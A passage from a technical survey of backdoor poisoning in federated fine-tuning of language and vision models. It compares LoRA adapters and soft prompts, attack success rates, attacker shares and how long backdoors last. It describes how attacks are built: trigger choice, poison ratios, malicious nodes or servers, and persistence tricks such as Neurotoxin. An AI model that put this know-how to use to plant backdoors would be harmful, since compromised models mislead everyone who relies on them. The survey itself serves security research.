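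When 10% of every client's examples carried the trigger, the ASR was between 93% and 99.5% for both models, both question sets and both kinds of trigger. The adverb worked about as well as the letter strings. When only 2% of the examples carried the trigger, the ASR exceeded 70%, and from 6% upward it leveled off near 95%.

The result changes when only some clients have contaminated data. With a poison ratio of 10% at each affected client, the ASR was under 1% when one client in ten was affected and over 60% when four were. In the four-client case, 4% of all the training data was poisoned, but the ASR was higher when 2% was poisoned and spread evenly over all ten clients.

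Simple averaging would not predict this. If a client's push toward the backdoor grew in proportion to its poisoned examples, the total push would be the same however the examples were distributed. The push probably grows more slowly, because a client that trains on many poisoned examples soon produces the target output locally, and the remaining examples then change its adapter very little. Ten clients with a few examples each avoid this. The clean clients may also weaken the backdoor, for instance by training on ordinary questions that contain the adverb. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

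### Measuring the backdoor's part of an update

To follow the backdoor during training, *Revisiting Backdoor Threat* introduces the backdoor signal-to-noise ratio (BSNR). Let a be the average update of the affected clients in a round and c the average update of the clean ones. The difference between them serves as an estimate of the direction in which the poisoned examples push the model:

v = (a − c) / ‖a − c‖

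The BSNR then compares the part of the shared model's update Δ that lies along v with everything else in it:

BSNR = (Δ·v)² / ‖Δ − (Δ·v)v‖²

If the update has length 0.3 along v and 0.6 perpendicular to it, the BSNR is 0.09/0.36, or 0.25.

If clients are weighted equally and a fraction ρ of them is affected, the shared update is Δ = c + ρ(a − c). The second term lies along v and has length ρ‖a − c‖, so the signal grows with the share of affected clients. If c had no component along v and the difference between the groups stayed constant, the numerator would grow in proportion to ρ². The paper instead predicts and reports roughly linear growth, which is possible because the difference between the groups can change with ρ.

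The measured BSNR rose quickly, peaked and then declined slowly. The peak came earlier when more clients were affected. Its height increased until about half the clients were affected and then decreased. The researchers attribute this decrease to the measurement, because a handful of clean clients gives an unreliable c. The decline within a run occurs because examples push the model less once it has learned them, not because it is forgetting the backdoor.

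The BSNR describes how a backdoor enters the model, but computing it requires knowing which clients are affected, and a real server lacks this information. It is also undefined when all clients are affected, the case with ASRs of 93% or more, because there is no clean group for comparison. The vector v also includes every other difference between the two groups. Yan and colleagues' measurements on image classifiers suggest that, with one affected client, much of v may be that client's random noise. The study does not test whether a higher BSNR predicts a higher ASR across runs.

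### More clients, more models

Zhao and colleagues used the same kind of contamination in a federation of 25 clients, each with a poison ratio of 10%, again with rank-4 adapters and 100 rounds. The target output was the answer plus a fixed sentence directing the reader to a web link. The runs without defenses covered four question-answering datasets and four triggers: rare letter strings, a harmless sentence, separate words in different parts of the prompt, and a rewriting of the text in biblical style.

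The ASR was above 92% in 13 of the 16 combinations. Two of the three exceptions used the composite trigger, which places separate words in different parts of the prompt. Its ASR was only 21% and 48% on the two datasets that consist only of questions, where the words were in the instruction and the question. It was 97% and 99% on the two datasets whose prompts also include a passage, where the words were in the passage and the question. The paper doesn't investigate the cause of this large difference.

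Using 25 clients instead of ten gave no protection. With ten clients, Vicuna-7B had an ASR of 96% with the letter strings and 91% with the sentence. With 25 clients, apparently for the same model, the ASRs were 98% and 95%. This fits the averaging formula, in which the fraction of poisoned clients matters, not their number.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the letter-string attack on nine models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, and it succeeded most of the time on all of them. The attack success rate (ASR) was 80% for Llama-3.2-1B, 99% for Llama-2-7B and 98% for Llama-2-70B. Vicuna-7B had the lowest rate, 78%.

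Zhao and colleagues provide stronger evidence than Chen and colleagues that backdoored models behave normally without the trigger. For all four datasets, they also trained a federation on clean data. On ordinary questions, the backdoored models' accuracy was at most about four points lower than the clean models', and sometimes slightly higher. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the reference, so a model that added the link sentence indiscriminately should have lost most of its score. The paper doesn't report how often the models added the sentence without the trigger, but this comparison rules out a very high rate on the datasets where accuracy was high.

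### One attacker among sixteen peers

A backdoor is easier to plant when every client holds contaminated text. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) tested a single malicious participant, though in a network without a server. The network has sixteen nodes, each with three neighbors. In every round, a node trains its LoRA adapter, sends it to its neighbors and averages it with the three adapters it receives. The attacker trains its adapter to make the model refuse any request that contains a trigger word. It discards the adapters its neighbors send, so honest training never dilutes its copy of the backdoor.

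The attacker is one node in sixteen, but its adapter makes up a quarter of the average at each of its neighbors. After 24 rounds, those neighbors had average attack success rates (ASRs) of 48% and 53% for Llama-2-7B-Chat on two sets of instructions, and 63% and 60% for Qwen3-8B. With Llama on the first set, the ASR at the worst-affected honest node reached 78%, compared with a refusal rate of 5% without an attacker. Honest nodes also spread the backdoor, because the adapters they send out contain part of it.

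The results on the two sets of instructions are similar partly because the researchers had the attacker poison 15% of its data on one and 30% on the other, so that the attacks would be about equally strong without a defense.

For about ten rounds, the neighbors' ASR was no higher than in a network that excluded the attacker, but it then climbed above 50%. Anyone who stopped the experiment after ten rounds would have concluded that the attack had failed. The delay also fits Chen and colleagues' results, where a modest increase in the attackers' weight produced a large jump in ASR.

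Fine-tuning otherwise went well. The loss on held-out ordinary data was 1.236 (a perplexity of about 3.4) for the undefended Llama network on the first set, and 1.239 when the nodes rejected every malicious adapter. Chen and colleagues worked with the same base model and one of the same datasets, so planting a backdoor through LoRA does not normally produce a perplexity in the hundreds of thousands.

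In *When the Aggregator Cheats*, the malicious server fine-tunes the final model on poisoned examples just before release, because later updates from honest clients would probably weaken a backdoor planted earlier. The reported attack success rates are close to 100%, including for newer models such as LLaMA-3.1-8B. Newer models can evidently learn such backdoors when there is no later averaging to weaken them.

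### Why the results differ so much

The best-supported explanation is the share of updates that carry the backdoor. Two studies varied this share while keeping the model fixed. With one client in ten poisoned, the attack success rate (ASR) was under 1% in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat* and averaged 10% in Chen and colleagues' experiment. With four in ten, it was over 60% in the first and 68% in the second. These results are surprisingly close, since the two federations differed in rank, poison ratio, number of rounds and target, and only one had clients that deliberately enlarged their updates. When every client has some poisoned data, ASRs above 90% are typical.

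Mistral is not generally resistant to these attacks, so the choice of model explains less than Chen and colleagues' table suggests. Mistral's ASRs for insults were between 7% and 38% in that table, but Mistral-7B reached 98% in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. That experiment had poisoned data at every client, many more rounds and a different target, and any of these could account for the gap.

Refusals had a higher average ASR than insults on Qwen and Mistral, but on LLaMA insults had the higher average, at 68% compared with 61%. Refusals may be an easier target because chat models already refuse some requests, but with only three models and so much variation between runs, this remains a guess.

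The choice of trigger affects how well the attack works, but no kind of trigger is strongest everywhere. For insults on LLaMA, the order from strongest to weakest was CTBA, VPI, BadNets, MTBA and Sleeper. On Qwen, BadNets was strongest and VPI weakest. The composite trigger (CTBA) did best on LLaMA but worst in Zhao and colleagues' question-only datasets, possibly because models learn different things from the two versions of the trigger. Chen and colleagues report no tests with only one or two of the trigger's three words, so their model may have learned to react to any of them, which would make the trigger easier to learn.

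A plausible explanation for MTBA's weakness is that each of its three trigger words appears in only about a third of the poisoned examples, so the model sees less evidence for each. This would fit its sharp decline when there was less poisoned data or fewer attackers. The triggers for VPI and Sleeper are uncertain because the paper's printed examples for insults and refusals also contain the BadNets word. If the training data did too, those attacks did not test an opening phrase on its own.

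Chen and colleagues blame the attacks' instability partly on the limited training that federated fine-tuning allows. The late rise in the decentralized network supports this, as does the fact that they ran 10 or 20 rounds while the studies with the highest ASRs ran 100. But those studies also spread the poison more widely, and none of the four studies compares runs that differ only in the number of rounds.

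Finally, chance affects these results more than most of the tables show. Biswas and colleagues ran each experiment three times with different random seeds, but the other three studies don't report how much their ASRs varied between runs. For Qwen3-8B on the first set of instructions, the average ASR was 63%, with a standard deviation of 29 points. With three runs, the standard error of that average is about 16 points, so the apparent difference from Llama's 48% could easily disappear if the experiment were repeated.

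## Experiments with soft prompts and other small modules

A LoRA adapter changes the weight matrices that every input passes through, but a soft prompt leaves them unchanged. A backdoor in a prompt therefore has to work through a model that the attacker cannot alter. Experiments on image classification show that this is possible, although in the strongest of them the trigger causes much of the effect that seems to come from the prompt. There is little evidence on language models, and in the one federated test described below the backdoor failed to reach the shared prompt.

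### How a frozen model can respond to a trigger

Most of the experiments use CLIP, an OpenAI model with one encoder for images and one for text. The encoders produce vectors that can be compared directly. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the photograph's vector with the vectors of short descriptions, one for each class, such as "a photo of a dog," and picks the closest. Prompt tuning usually replaces the words "a photo of a" with trainable vectors. Both encoders stay frozen, and clients send only the trained vectors to the server.

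The prompt goes into the text encoder, while the image and any trigger in it go into the image encoder. The prompt therefore cannot change how CLIP encodes the trigger, only the class vectors with which CLIP compares the result. Let f be the vector of a clean image and f* the vector of the same image with the trigger. Let w_y be the vector of the correct class and w_t that of the attacker's target class, with all vectors scaled to length 1. On the clean image, the correct class wins by a margin of

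m = (w_y − w_t) · f

For the target class to beat the correct one on the triggered image, the trigger has to overcome that margin:

(w_t − w_y) · (f* − f) > m

If the trigger does not change the image encoder's output, f* equals f, so the left side is zero and no prompt can create a backdoor. If the trigger shifts the image's vector, a poisoned prompt can turn the target's class vector toward that shift. Suppose the margin is 0.10 and the left side is 0.04 under an honest prompt, so the trigger does not change the prediction. A poisoned prompt that raises the left side to 0.12 and keeps the margin at 0.10 makes the backdoor work without harming the classification of clean images. The attacker can also keep the prompt unchanged and design a trigger that shifts the image's vector further.

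A soft prompt can do more in a language model because it can change how later layers represent a trigger word, even though every weight is frozen. The trigger's input vector is fixed, but the prompt and the text pass through the same layers, where attention mixes information between positions.

### Poisoned prompts on CLIP

*SABRE-FL* (Khan, Chandio and Anwar, 2025) adapted the BadCLIP attack to federated prompt learning. BadCLIP comes from centralized training, where it reaches an ASR of almost 100%. Its trigger is a faint noise pattern, which the attacker optimizes together with the prompt so that triggered images move toward the target class. The prompt also varies with the image, so the trigger can affect the class vectors too, but only through the frozen image encoder's output.

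In the federated version, a quarter of the clients are malicious. Each malicious client adds its own noise pattern to some of its training images and relabels them as the target class. It then trains its prompt and sends the prompt to a server that uses FedAvg. The table shows the results on five sets of photographs.

| Images | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy on clean images under attack | ASR |
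|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft models | 32.3% | 32.8% | 93.9% |
| Flowers | 80.9% | 77.9% | 41.7% |
| Textures | 65.2% | 65.6% | 34.8% |
| Food | 90.7% | 90.0% | 20.6% |
| Cat and dog breeds | 94.5% | 94.2% | 16.3% |

Accuracy on clean images barely changed, so the prompts did not simply give every image the target label. The ASR was highest for aircraft, where the model is right only a third of the time, and lowest for the two easiest tasks. The margin formula may explain this, since a trigger needs less effect to change the prediction when the model already confuses the classes. The pattern isn't reliable, though. In a later run on Caltech-101, a set of everyday objects, the ASR was 58% even though accuracy was 97%. On the food photographs, the ASR ranged from 15% to 72%, with no consistent trend, as the researchers varied how unevenly the data were split among clients.

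Raising the attacker share to half the clients pushed the ASR above 80% on most datasets. With 32 clients, the ASR was similar to the figures in the table, ranging from 26% for cat and dog breeds to 90% for aircraft.

Optimized noise is more likely than a made-up word to fool a model that has no backdoor. If the noise could fool CLIP without a poisoned prompt, the ASR would overstate what the malicious clients had planted. Khan and colleagues did not test their triggers on a prompt trained without attackers. The closest they came was a test in which the server used a filter meant to exclude malicious clients, and the ASR fell to between 1% and 8% on all five datasets. Most of the effect in the table therefore seems to have come from the poisoned prompts.

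They also argue that the backdoor signal is weaker when the server averages only prompts. The attacker cannot change the image encoder, so the trigger has to push the prompt repeatedly in the same direction, and only that push survives averaging. This makes the attacker's optimization more sensitive to noise. The reasoning is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate this effect. The comparison with centralized BadCLIP changes several things at once, because the centralized attacker poisons a larger share of the data and no honest updates dilute its updates. Dilution would affect LoRA adapters or full models just as much. Showing that prompts in particular weaken the signal would require running the same attack in the same federation with different trainable modules.

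In *BadPromptFL*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report that another attack on CLIP-style models reached ASRs above 90% with few malicious clients. Those clients also optimize the trigger and the prompt together, so the ASR alone cannot show how much each contributes.

### A trigger aimed at the frozen backbone

In *ShadowFPT*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately make the attack depend mostly on the trigger. Before the federation starts, the attacker optimizes a small image patch against CLIP's frozen image encoder so that images carrying it produce vectors close to those of the target class. During training, the malicious client keeps adapting the patch to the current shared prompt. It also trains its own prompt on clean and triggered images and sends the server only that prompt.

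The attack relies mainly on the frozen model, or backbone, which the attacker has to know but doesn't have to control. The attacker cannot change either encoder, the training protocol or the server's averaging. Every client in such a federation already has a copy of the backbone, so an ordinary client could carry out the attack if it has some images of the class it wants to target. It doesn't need outside data, because attackers who prepared the patch on their own images did almost as well as those who used a public collection.

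The simulated federation had 20 clients, one of them malicious, and ran for 20 rounds. With trainable vectors in the text encoder and plain FedAvg, the ASR was between 91% and 100% on three datasets (everyday objects, flowers and human actions). The setting may have helped the attacker, because each client held five classes that no other client had. Only the attacker had real images of the target class, so no honest client had examples that would directly correct how the shared prompt represented that class. On the flowers dataset, average accuracy on clean images was 61%, compared with 67% under the strongest rival attack.

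An ablation on Caltech-101 shows how the work divides between the trigger and the prompt. The researchers averaged the ASR over nine ways of combining the clients' prompts, eight of which were more robust than FedAvg or included a defense:

- With a random patch in place of the prepared one, the ASR was 21%.
- With the prepared patch and no attack during federated training, it was 50%.
- With the full attack, it was 90%.

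In the second case nobody had sent a poisoned prompt, yet half of the triggered images were still assigned to the target class. A pattern that fools an untampered model is usually called an adversarial example, and an attacker can use one without joining the federation. At most the other 40 points could count as a planted backdoor. The poisoned prompt may account for even less, because the attack also keeps adapting the patch during training, and the ablation seems to have removed both together.

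A poisoned prompt achieves little when the trigger gets no such help, as older attacks show. BadNets, which here used a fixed visible pattern as its trigger, reached ASRs of only 2%, 7% and 1% on the three datasets under FedAvg. A3FL, which optimizes its trigger while anticipating how the shared model will change, reached 65%, 98% and 50%. Each attack had one malicious client in 20, so most of the difference came from the quality of the trigger.

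In their headline comparison, Zhai and colleagues report an increase in ASR from 20% for the best earlier attack to 90% for their own, but the 20% is A3FL's average over all nine ways of combining prompts on Caltech-101. Under plain FedAvg, the increase was from 65% to 92%. The results for some rival attacks need checking. Bad-PFL has exactly the same nine ASRs on Caltech-101 for prompts in the text encoder as for prompts in the image encoder, which is hard to explain except as a copying error.

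The malicious prompts in this attack lay close to the honest ones when the researchers projected them onto two dimensions. The prompts carried only part of the attack, so this result doesn't show that an ordinary-looking prompt can carry a strong backdoor by itself. The rest of the attack never passes through the updates, so a server could not remove it by checking prompts.

### Soft prompts on language models

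*BadPrompt* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2022), the first attack on trainable prompts for text, was centralized. It assumes that a malicious company trains a classifier for a customer with very little data. The experiments used RoBERTa-large with 16 training examples per class. The attack finds words that a clean model already associates with the target label, drops those that resemble examples of other labels, and learns which of the remaining words works best for each input. Across five datasets and two kinds of prompt, its ASR was between 89% and 99%, and the model's accuracy on clean text was between 85% and 92%.

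Some of the older methods that Cai and colleagues tested had even higher ASRs, but around 50% accuracy on the two-class tasks. A model that gave the target label to every input would be about as accurate on a balanced test set, so those ASRs are weak evidence of a backdoor.

In *BadPrompt*, the attacker trains the language model's weights along with the soft prompt, so the paper does not show what a soft prompt can do inside a frozen model. Its experiments also include no averaging and no honest participants.

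In *FedPrompt*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2022) come much closer to the question. They froze the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and T5 and had ten clients train a prompt of 20 vectors for 20 rounds. For BERT, each client sent about 16,000 numbers per round instead of 110 million. They used eight datasets, two each for sentiment, toxic language, spam and the relation between two sentences. One malicious client added a trigger word to its training examples, changed their labels to the target label and trained on these along with its clean data.

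One experiment tracked the attack round by round, using BERT to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The malicious client's own prompt reached an ASR of 100% after one round of local training, so a soft prompt can evidently make a frozen language model respond to a trigger word. However, the backdoor did not survive averaging, and the shared prompt's ASR stayed low.

Zhao, Du and colleagues also measured the attack success rate (ASR) in federations without an attacker, a comparison that most studies leave out. Without an attacker, the ASR reflects ordinary mistakes and any effect the trigger word has by itself. For BERT on film reviews, with data divided evenly, it was 12.4% without the attacker and 13.3% with one. Across all 48 combinations of dataset, model and data split, the attacker never raised the ASR by more than 5.8 points, and in 15 of them the ASR was lower with the attacker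 than without. The attacker may have planted a weak backdoor in models trained on one of the two spam datasets, where the ASR rose from almost zero to between 4% and 6% in all six combinations.

*FedPrompt* concludes that its method is robust against ordinary backdoor attacks and gives averaging as the likely reason. Its experiment supports a narrower claim, because only one client in ten was malicious, and that client poisoned its data but did not enlarge its update before sending it, as model replacement requires. LoRA backdoors were also weak with one affected client in ten but became effective with four, which *FedPrompt* did not test.

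Two other small modules, prefixes and bottleneck adapters, remain largely unexamined. Prefix tuning adds trainable vectors at every layer of the model, not just before the input. Bottleneck adapters are small networks inserted between the frozen layers. Zhao, Du and colleagues trained prefixes on T5 in their federation but measured only accuracy. None of the studies described here tests an attack on either module in a federated language model.

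### Soft prompts compared with LoRA

| | Soft prompt | LoRA adapter |
|---|---|---|
| What a client trains | Vectors placed before the input | Factors B and A, which change the weight matrices |
| What the server averages | The vectors themselves | Usually each factor separately |
| Language models, one affected client in ten | ASR at most 5.8 points above a clean federation | ASR under 1% in one study, about 10% in another |
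| Language models, four affected clients in ten | Not tested in *FedPrompt* | ASR over 60% in both studies |
| Language models, poisoned text at every client | Not tested in *FedPrompt* | ASR usually above 90% |

A soft prompt is a single list of numbers, so the server can average prompts exactly, and a lone attacker avoids the small extra loss that comes from averaging LoRA's factors separately. No experiment here compares prompts and adapters on the same model with the same trigger and attacker share, so it is unclear whether a diluted prompt affects the model as much as an equally diluted adapter.

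The high ASRs on CLIP cannot substitute for that comparison. They come from image classification, mostly with triggers optimized against the model, while the LoRA attacks on language models used fixed words, phrases or writing styles. The CLIP attack most similar to those is BadNets, which uses a fixed pattern. Its ASRs were 7% or less, but only one client in 20 was malicious.

Soft prompts have an advantage over merged LoRA adapters once someone discovers a backdoor, because deleting the prompt restores the original model, although it also removes the task training. Deletion would probably not stop a trigger like the one in *ShadowFPT*, which the attacker first optimized against CLIP using ordinary written descriptions rather than a trained prompt.

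## How long a backdoor lasts after the attackers leave

In most of the language-model experiments described so far, attackers kept sending poisoned updates until training ended. In a long-running federation, they may lose control of their clients sooner, and honest clients then go on training the weights that hold the backdoor. The most detailed evidence on how LoRA affects a backdoor's survival comes from a vision transformer, where the effect depended on how long the attack had lasted. Earlier work on language models without adapters had already found signs that the length of the attack mattered.

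### Language models trained in full

Neurotoxin, a 2022 attack, keeps the backdoor out of the weights that honest clients change most, so later honest updates are less likely to overwrite it. A small fraction of the weights accounts for most of the norm of an averaged honest update, and a malicious client can estimate which ones from the previous round's change to the shared model.

The main test in *Neurotoxin* used an LSTM, a recurrent network, to predict the next word in Reddit posts. Ten of 8,000 clients took part in each round, and one of the ten was malicious during the attack. The server applied norm clipping. The attack lasted 40 rounds. After it ended, an ordinary backdoor's ASR stayed above 50% for 11 rounds, and Neurotoxin's did so for 67. The researchers describe this as five times as long, but 67 is about six times 11.

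The experiments also varied the length of the attack. Each cell in the table below gives the lifespan of the ordinary backdoor, then Neurotoxin's, for one of three sets of trigger sentences.

| Trigger sentences | 40 rounds of attack | 60 rounds | 80 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 11 / 67 | 18 / 110 | 44 / 197 | 55 / 235 |
| Second set | 17 / 70 | 25 / 105 | 78 / 123 | 108 / 173 |
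| Third set | 18 / 54 | 63 / 147 | 124 / 235 | 159 / 173 |

Continuing an attack can make a backdoor last longer even after its ASR reaches 100%. The ordinary attack reached 100% after 40 rounds, and another 60 rounds made its backdoor last five to nine times as long. After 40 rounds of attack, Neurotoxin's backdoor lasted three to six times as long as the ordinary one. After 100 rounds, the longest attack, it lasted only 1.1 to 4.3 times as long.

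On GPT-2, a transformer with about 120 million parameters, Neurotoxin backdoors did not last significantly longer than ordinary ones. Both kinds were much easier to plant there, and the ordinary one kept a much higher ASR after the attack than it did on the LSTM. The researchers suggest that large models are harder to clean. The attack on GPT-2 also began in the first round, while the attack on the LSTM began after 2,000 rounds. This difference probably does not explain the GPT-2 backdoor's persistence, because an early start should have weakened it if Bagdasaryan and colleagues' results on early planting apply.

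*SDBA* (Choe, Park and colleagues, 2025) added a second restriction by confining the backdoor to the layers where it took hold best. The researchers first trained GPT-2 on Reddit posts with honest clients until it converged, then made one of the ten clients in each round malicious for 30 rounds. The 50% lifespans were 355 rounds for the ordinary attack, 391 for Neurotoxin and 565 for SDBA. With norm clipping, Neurotoxin lasted 423 rounds and SDBA 561. When the server instead added a little random noise to the updates, Neurotoxin lasted 188 rounds and SDBA 380.

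These results agree with the earlier finding that Neurotoxin gains little on GPT-2. Within the layers that SDBA attacks in this model, avoiding the most heavily updated weights made the backdoor fade sooner, so SDBA's gain came from the choice of layers. An attacker in a LoRA federation has less freedom to choose layers, because the federation decides which matrices get an adapter.

It is unclear when the lifespans in the SDBA paper start. The paper's formula counts from the beginning of the attack, but the ordinary backdoor on an LSTM has a lifespan of 36 rounds after a 100-round attack, which makes sense only if the count starts at the end. For GPT-2, the choice of starting point changes the lifespan by at most 30 rounds. Under norm clipping, SDBA's lifespan is 561 rounds whether the threshold is a 50% or a 20% attack success rate (ASR). Either the ASR fell from above 50% to below 20% in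 a single round, or the experiment stopped while the backdoor was still working.

Choe and colleagues also tested a T5 model with 220 million parameters on question answering, with 100 clients and only five rounds of attack. SDBA reached a higher ASR than Neurotoxin and lasted longer, but the paper shows this only in a graph and gives no lifespan.

How long a backdoor lasts can differ widely between experiments, even on one task. The benchmark *BackFed* (2025) used model replacement for 200 rounds on an LSTM trained on Reddit posts and on ALBERT, a small transformer, trained to judge the sentiment of tweets. On both models, the ASR was still above 95% when the experiments ended, 200 rounds after the attack. In *Neurotoxin*, the ASR of the ordinary backdoor in an LSTM trained on Reddit posts fell below 50% after 11 rounds, but the attack was a fifth as long and the server clipped its updates.

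### Lower ranks learn the backdoor more slowly

In *Watch Out for the Lifespan*, Vuillod, Moëllic and Dutertre (2025) extended the study of how long backdoors last to LoRA. They fine-tuned a vision transformer, pretrained on ordinary photographs, to recognize types of land use in the 27,000 satellite images of the EuroSat dataset. They compared training all 85.9 million of the model's parameters with using LoRA at ranks 32, 8 and 2 on two of the attention matrices in each block. At rank 2, the clients trained 81,400 parameters.

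The federation had 100 clients, five of them malicious, and the server picked ten at random for each of 1,500 rounds. Each malicious client put a small colored patch on a quarter of its images and relabeled them as the target class, so about 1.25% of all the training data was poisoned. The server clipped every update to a norm of 1 before averaging. (The adapters started from the leading directions of the pretrained weights, a variant called PiSSA, but the standard starting values led to the same conclusions.)

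With an attack window of 30 rounds, the final ASR was 92% at rank 32, 87% at rank 8 and 83% at rank 2. Accuracy on clean images was about 97% in every case. The backdoor also disappeared sooner at lower ranks. The clearest example is A3FL, the attack that keeps optimizing its trigger. Its ASR took 400 rounds to fall below 60% at rank 32 and 90 rounds at rank 8.

To see why, Vuillod and colleagues repeated the experiment without removing the attackers. The ordinary patch attack hardly worked for the first 15 rounds, while the model learned the honest task, but then its success rate rose quickly. The table below shows how many rounds the model needed to reach 95% on each task.

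| | Full training | Rank 32 | Rank 8 | Rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 7 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| ASR | 29 | 30 | 32 | 53 |

At rank 2, the attackers had not finished planting the backdoor when a 30-round window ended. A3FL reached an ASR of 95% after 18 rounds at rank 32 and after 26 rounds at rank 8, which left 12 rounds to reinforce the backdoor at rank 32 but only 4 at rank 8.

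Backdoors with similar ASRs at the end of an attack can last for very different lengths of time. With full training, Vuillod and colleagues ended the patch attack after 40, 70 or 100 rounds. The final ASRs were 93.5%, 99.1% and 99.8%, but the backdoor lasted more than three times as long after the longest attack as after the shortest. *Neurotoxin* reported the same pattern on a different kind of model.

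Results from a short window also depend more on chance. With five malicious clients among 100 and ten selected per round, about 58% of rounds contain no attacker. A 30-round window contains about 15 malicious updates on average, but random selection could add several more. The paper mentions no repeated runs.

### After a long attack, the order reverses

When the attack window lasted 200 rounds, the backdoor lasted longer at lower ranks. The toy model of planting and forgetting produces the same crossover. The table gives the 60% lifespans of the patch attack on EuroSat, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs.

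| Dataset | Full training | Rank 32 | Rank 8 | Rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSat | 330 | 767 | 960 | over 1,500 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 200 | 203 | 230 |
| GTSRB | 365 | 699 | 887 | 986 |

The difference in backdoor lifespan between full training and LoRA is more consistent across datasets than the difference between LoRA ranks. On all three datasets, the backdoor lasted about twice as long at rank 32 as under full training. Lowering the rank from 32 to 2 roughly doubled the lifespan again on EuroSat, but added only 41% on GTSRB and 15% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor lasted practically the same time at ranks 32 and 8.

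It is also unclear when these counts start. The study's formula counts rounds from the beginning of training, which fits a value of over 1,500 in a run of 1,500 rounds. But the CIFAR-10 value of 90 would then fall in the middle of the attack, long after the ASR had passed 95%. If the EuroSat figures include the attack window, the backdoor lasted 130 rounds after the attack under full training and 567 at rank 32. That makes the ratio more than four instead of about two, but doesn't change the order of the ranks.

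The number of attackers mattered more than the share of data each one poisoned, as the EuroSat results show.

| Malicious clients | Full training | Rank 32 | Rank 8 | Rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 369 | 577 | 587 | 589 |
| 5 | 330 | 767 | 960 | over 1,500 |
| 10 | 363 | 812 | 982 | 1,254 |

With two attackers, the differences between ranks almost vanish, probably because planting the backdoor was slow again. At rank 2, the ASR took 186 rounds to reach 95%, which left the attackers 14 rounds to reinforce the backdoor, compared with 112 at rank 32. No fixed number of rounds separates a long attack window from a short one, since 200 rounds is long for five attackers but short for two.

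With five attackers, the rank-2 backdoor lasted over 1,500 rounds when they poisoned 25% of their data, 1,166 rounds at 50%, and over 1,500 at 100%. Increasing the poison ratio should not shorten the lifespan and then lengthen it again, so chance can probably change a rank-2 result by several hundred rounds. Rank 2 still had the longest lifespan at all three ratios.

The same experiments also changed how the attacks ranked. With full training and a 30-round window, A3FL lasted longest, but Vuillod and colleagues conclude from results with the longer window that this was because it planted the backdoor quickly. DBA, which splits the trigger into pieces that attackers plant separately, did well when given more time. At rank 2 with a 200-round window, the plain patch outlasted both DBA and Neurotoxin, which was designed for persistence.

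The effect of rank also appeared in a second architecture, the Swin Transformer. When the researchers added adapters to the feed-forward layers as well as the attention matrices, the number of trainable parameters rose sixfold and the backdoor's lifespan fell toward its length under full training. The backdoor still lasted longer at lower ranks, although its lifespan became less stable.

### Does honest training overwrite the backdoor more slowly?

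Vuillod and colleagues argue that backdoors last longer under LoRA because it slows the whole training process, including the part that erases them. They first compared the model's internal representations of images at the end of the attack and 1,000 rounds later. At the end of the attack, the representations of triggered images lay close to the target class under both full training and rank-2 LoRA. After another 1,000 rounds, they were still close to the target class under rank-2 LoRA but had returned to their true classes under full training. The representations of ordinary images had also shifted much more under full training.

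Their second piece of evidence is how far the parameters drifted. Every 50 rounds, they subtracted the parameters of 50 rounds earlier from the current ones and took the standard deviation of the differences. After round 500, the standard deviation at rank 2 was about 0.000025, roughly a fiftieth of the value for full training. At rank 32, it was about a tenth of the full-training value. Models that drifted less kept the backdoor longer, as the explanation predicts.

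How much this supports the explanation depends on which parameters the calculation covers, and the paper does not specify them. If it covers the whole model, the frozen weights count as differences of zero and pull the result down. Rank 2 trains about 0.095% of the parameters. Suppose each of these moves as much as a parameter does under full training, and the rest do not move at all. The standard deviation is then smaller by a factor of

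√(85,900,000 / 81,400) ≈ 32

For rank 32, which trains about 1.19 million parameters, the same calculation gives 8.5. These factors are not far from the reported 50 and 10. On this reading, the trained parameters moved only about 1.5 times less at rank 2 than under full training, and about 1.2 times less at rank 32. The frozen weights cannot help the backdoor last, because an attacker who sends adapters has planted it in the trained weights.

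If the calculation covers only the trained parameters, it compares entries of the factors B and A with entries of whole weight matrices. The same change in one factor can change the product BA by more or less, depending on the size of the other factor. Measuring the drift of the merged matrices W₀ + BA would avoid both problems.

*Chameleon* explains forgetting through the honest clients' data instead of their weights. In its experiment, a backdoor planted in a single round made an image classifier mistake cars in front of striped walls for birds. Removing ordinary car images from the honest clients' data made the backdoor last much longer, because no honest client was teaching the model that similar pictures showed cars. Removing bird images made it fade sooner, and removing other classes had little effect.

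This helps explain why backdoors last longer on some tasks than on others, but not why rank affects how long they last. Vuillod and colleagues used the same task at every rank within each dataset, so honest clients had the same kinds of examples to correct the backdoor. Something about the training itself must have made those examples less effective.

### The shared learning rate

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Vuillod and colleagues used the same fixed rate, 0.002, for full training and for every rank, so it is hard to separate the effects of rank and training speed on how long the backdoor lasts. At rank 2, the model took twice as many rounds as at rank 32 to reach 95% accuracy on the honest task. A higher learning rate at rank 2 might have closed that gap, and the backdoor might then have faded sooner.

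But early training speed cannot explain the whole result. On EuroSat, full training and rank 32 learned both tasks equally fast, yet the backdoor lasted more than twice as long at rank 32. On GTSRB, the backdoor reached an ASR of 95% after 24 rounds under full training and 26 at rank 32, but its lifespan was 365 under full training and 699 at rank 32. Rank 8 learned only slightly more slowly than rank 32. Early speed differs greatly only at rank 2, so the shared learning rate could matter most there.

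How fast a backdoor fades in the first 50 rounds may also be a poor guide to how fast it fades later. Clipping could have held back full training at first, making it look similar to adapter training. Hundreds of rounds later, when the model has nearly finished learning, a constant learning rate may keep changing a network with all its weights in training more than it changes an adapter. In Lachnit and Karame's reruns on image classifiers, persistence depended strongly on whether the learning rate was constant or falling.

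Vuillod and colleagues acknowledge that the learning rate, the batch size and the adapter's starting values can affect how fast the model learns a backdoor. The published results don't include two experiments that would separate these effects from the effect of rank. One would vary the learning rate at a fixed rank. The other would tune the learning rate separately for each rank, so that honest training progressed equally fast, and then compare how long the backdoors last.

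### Resetting part of the adapter

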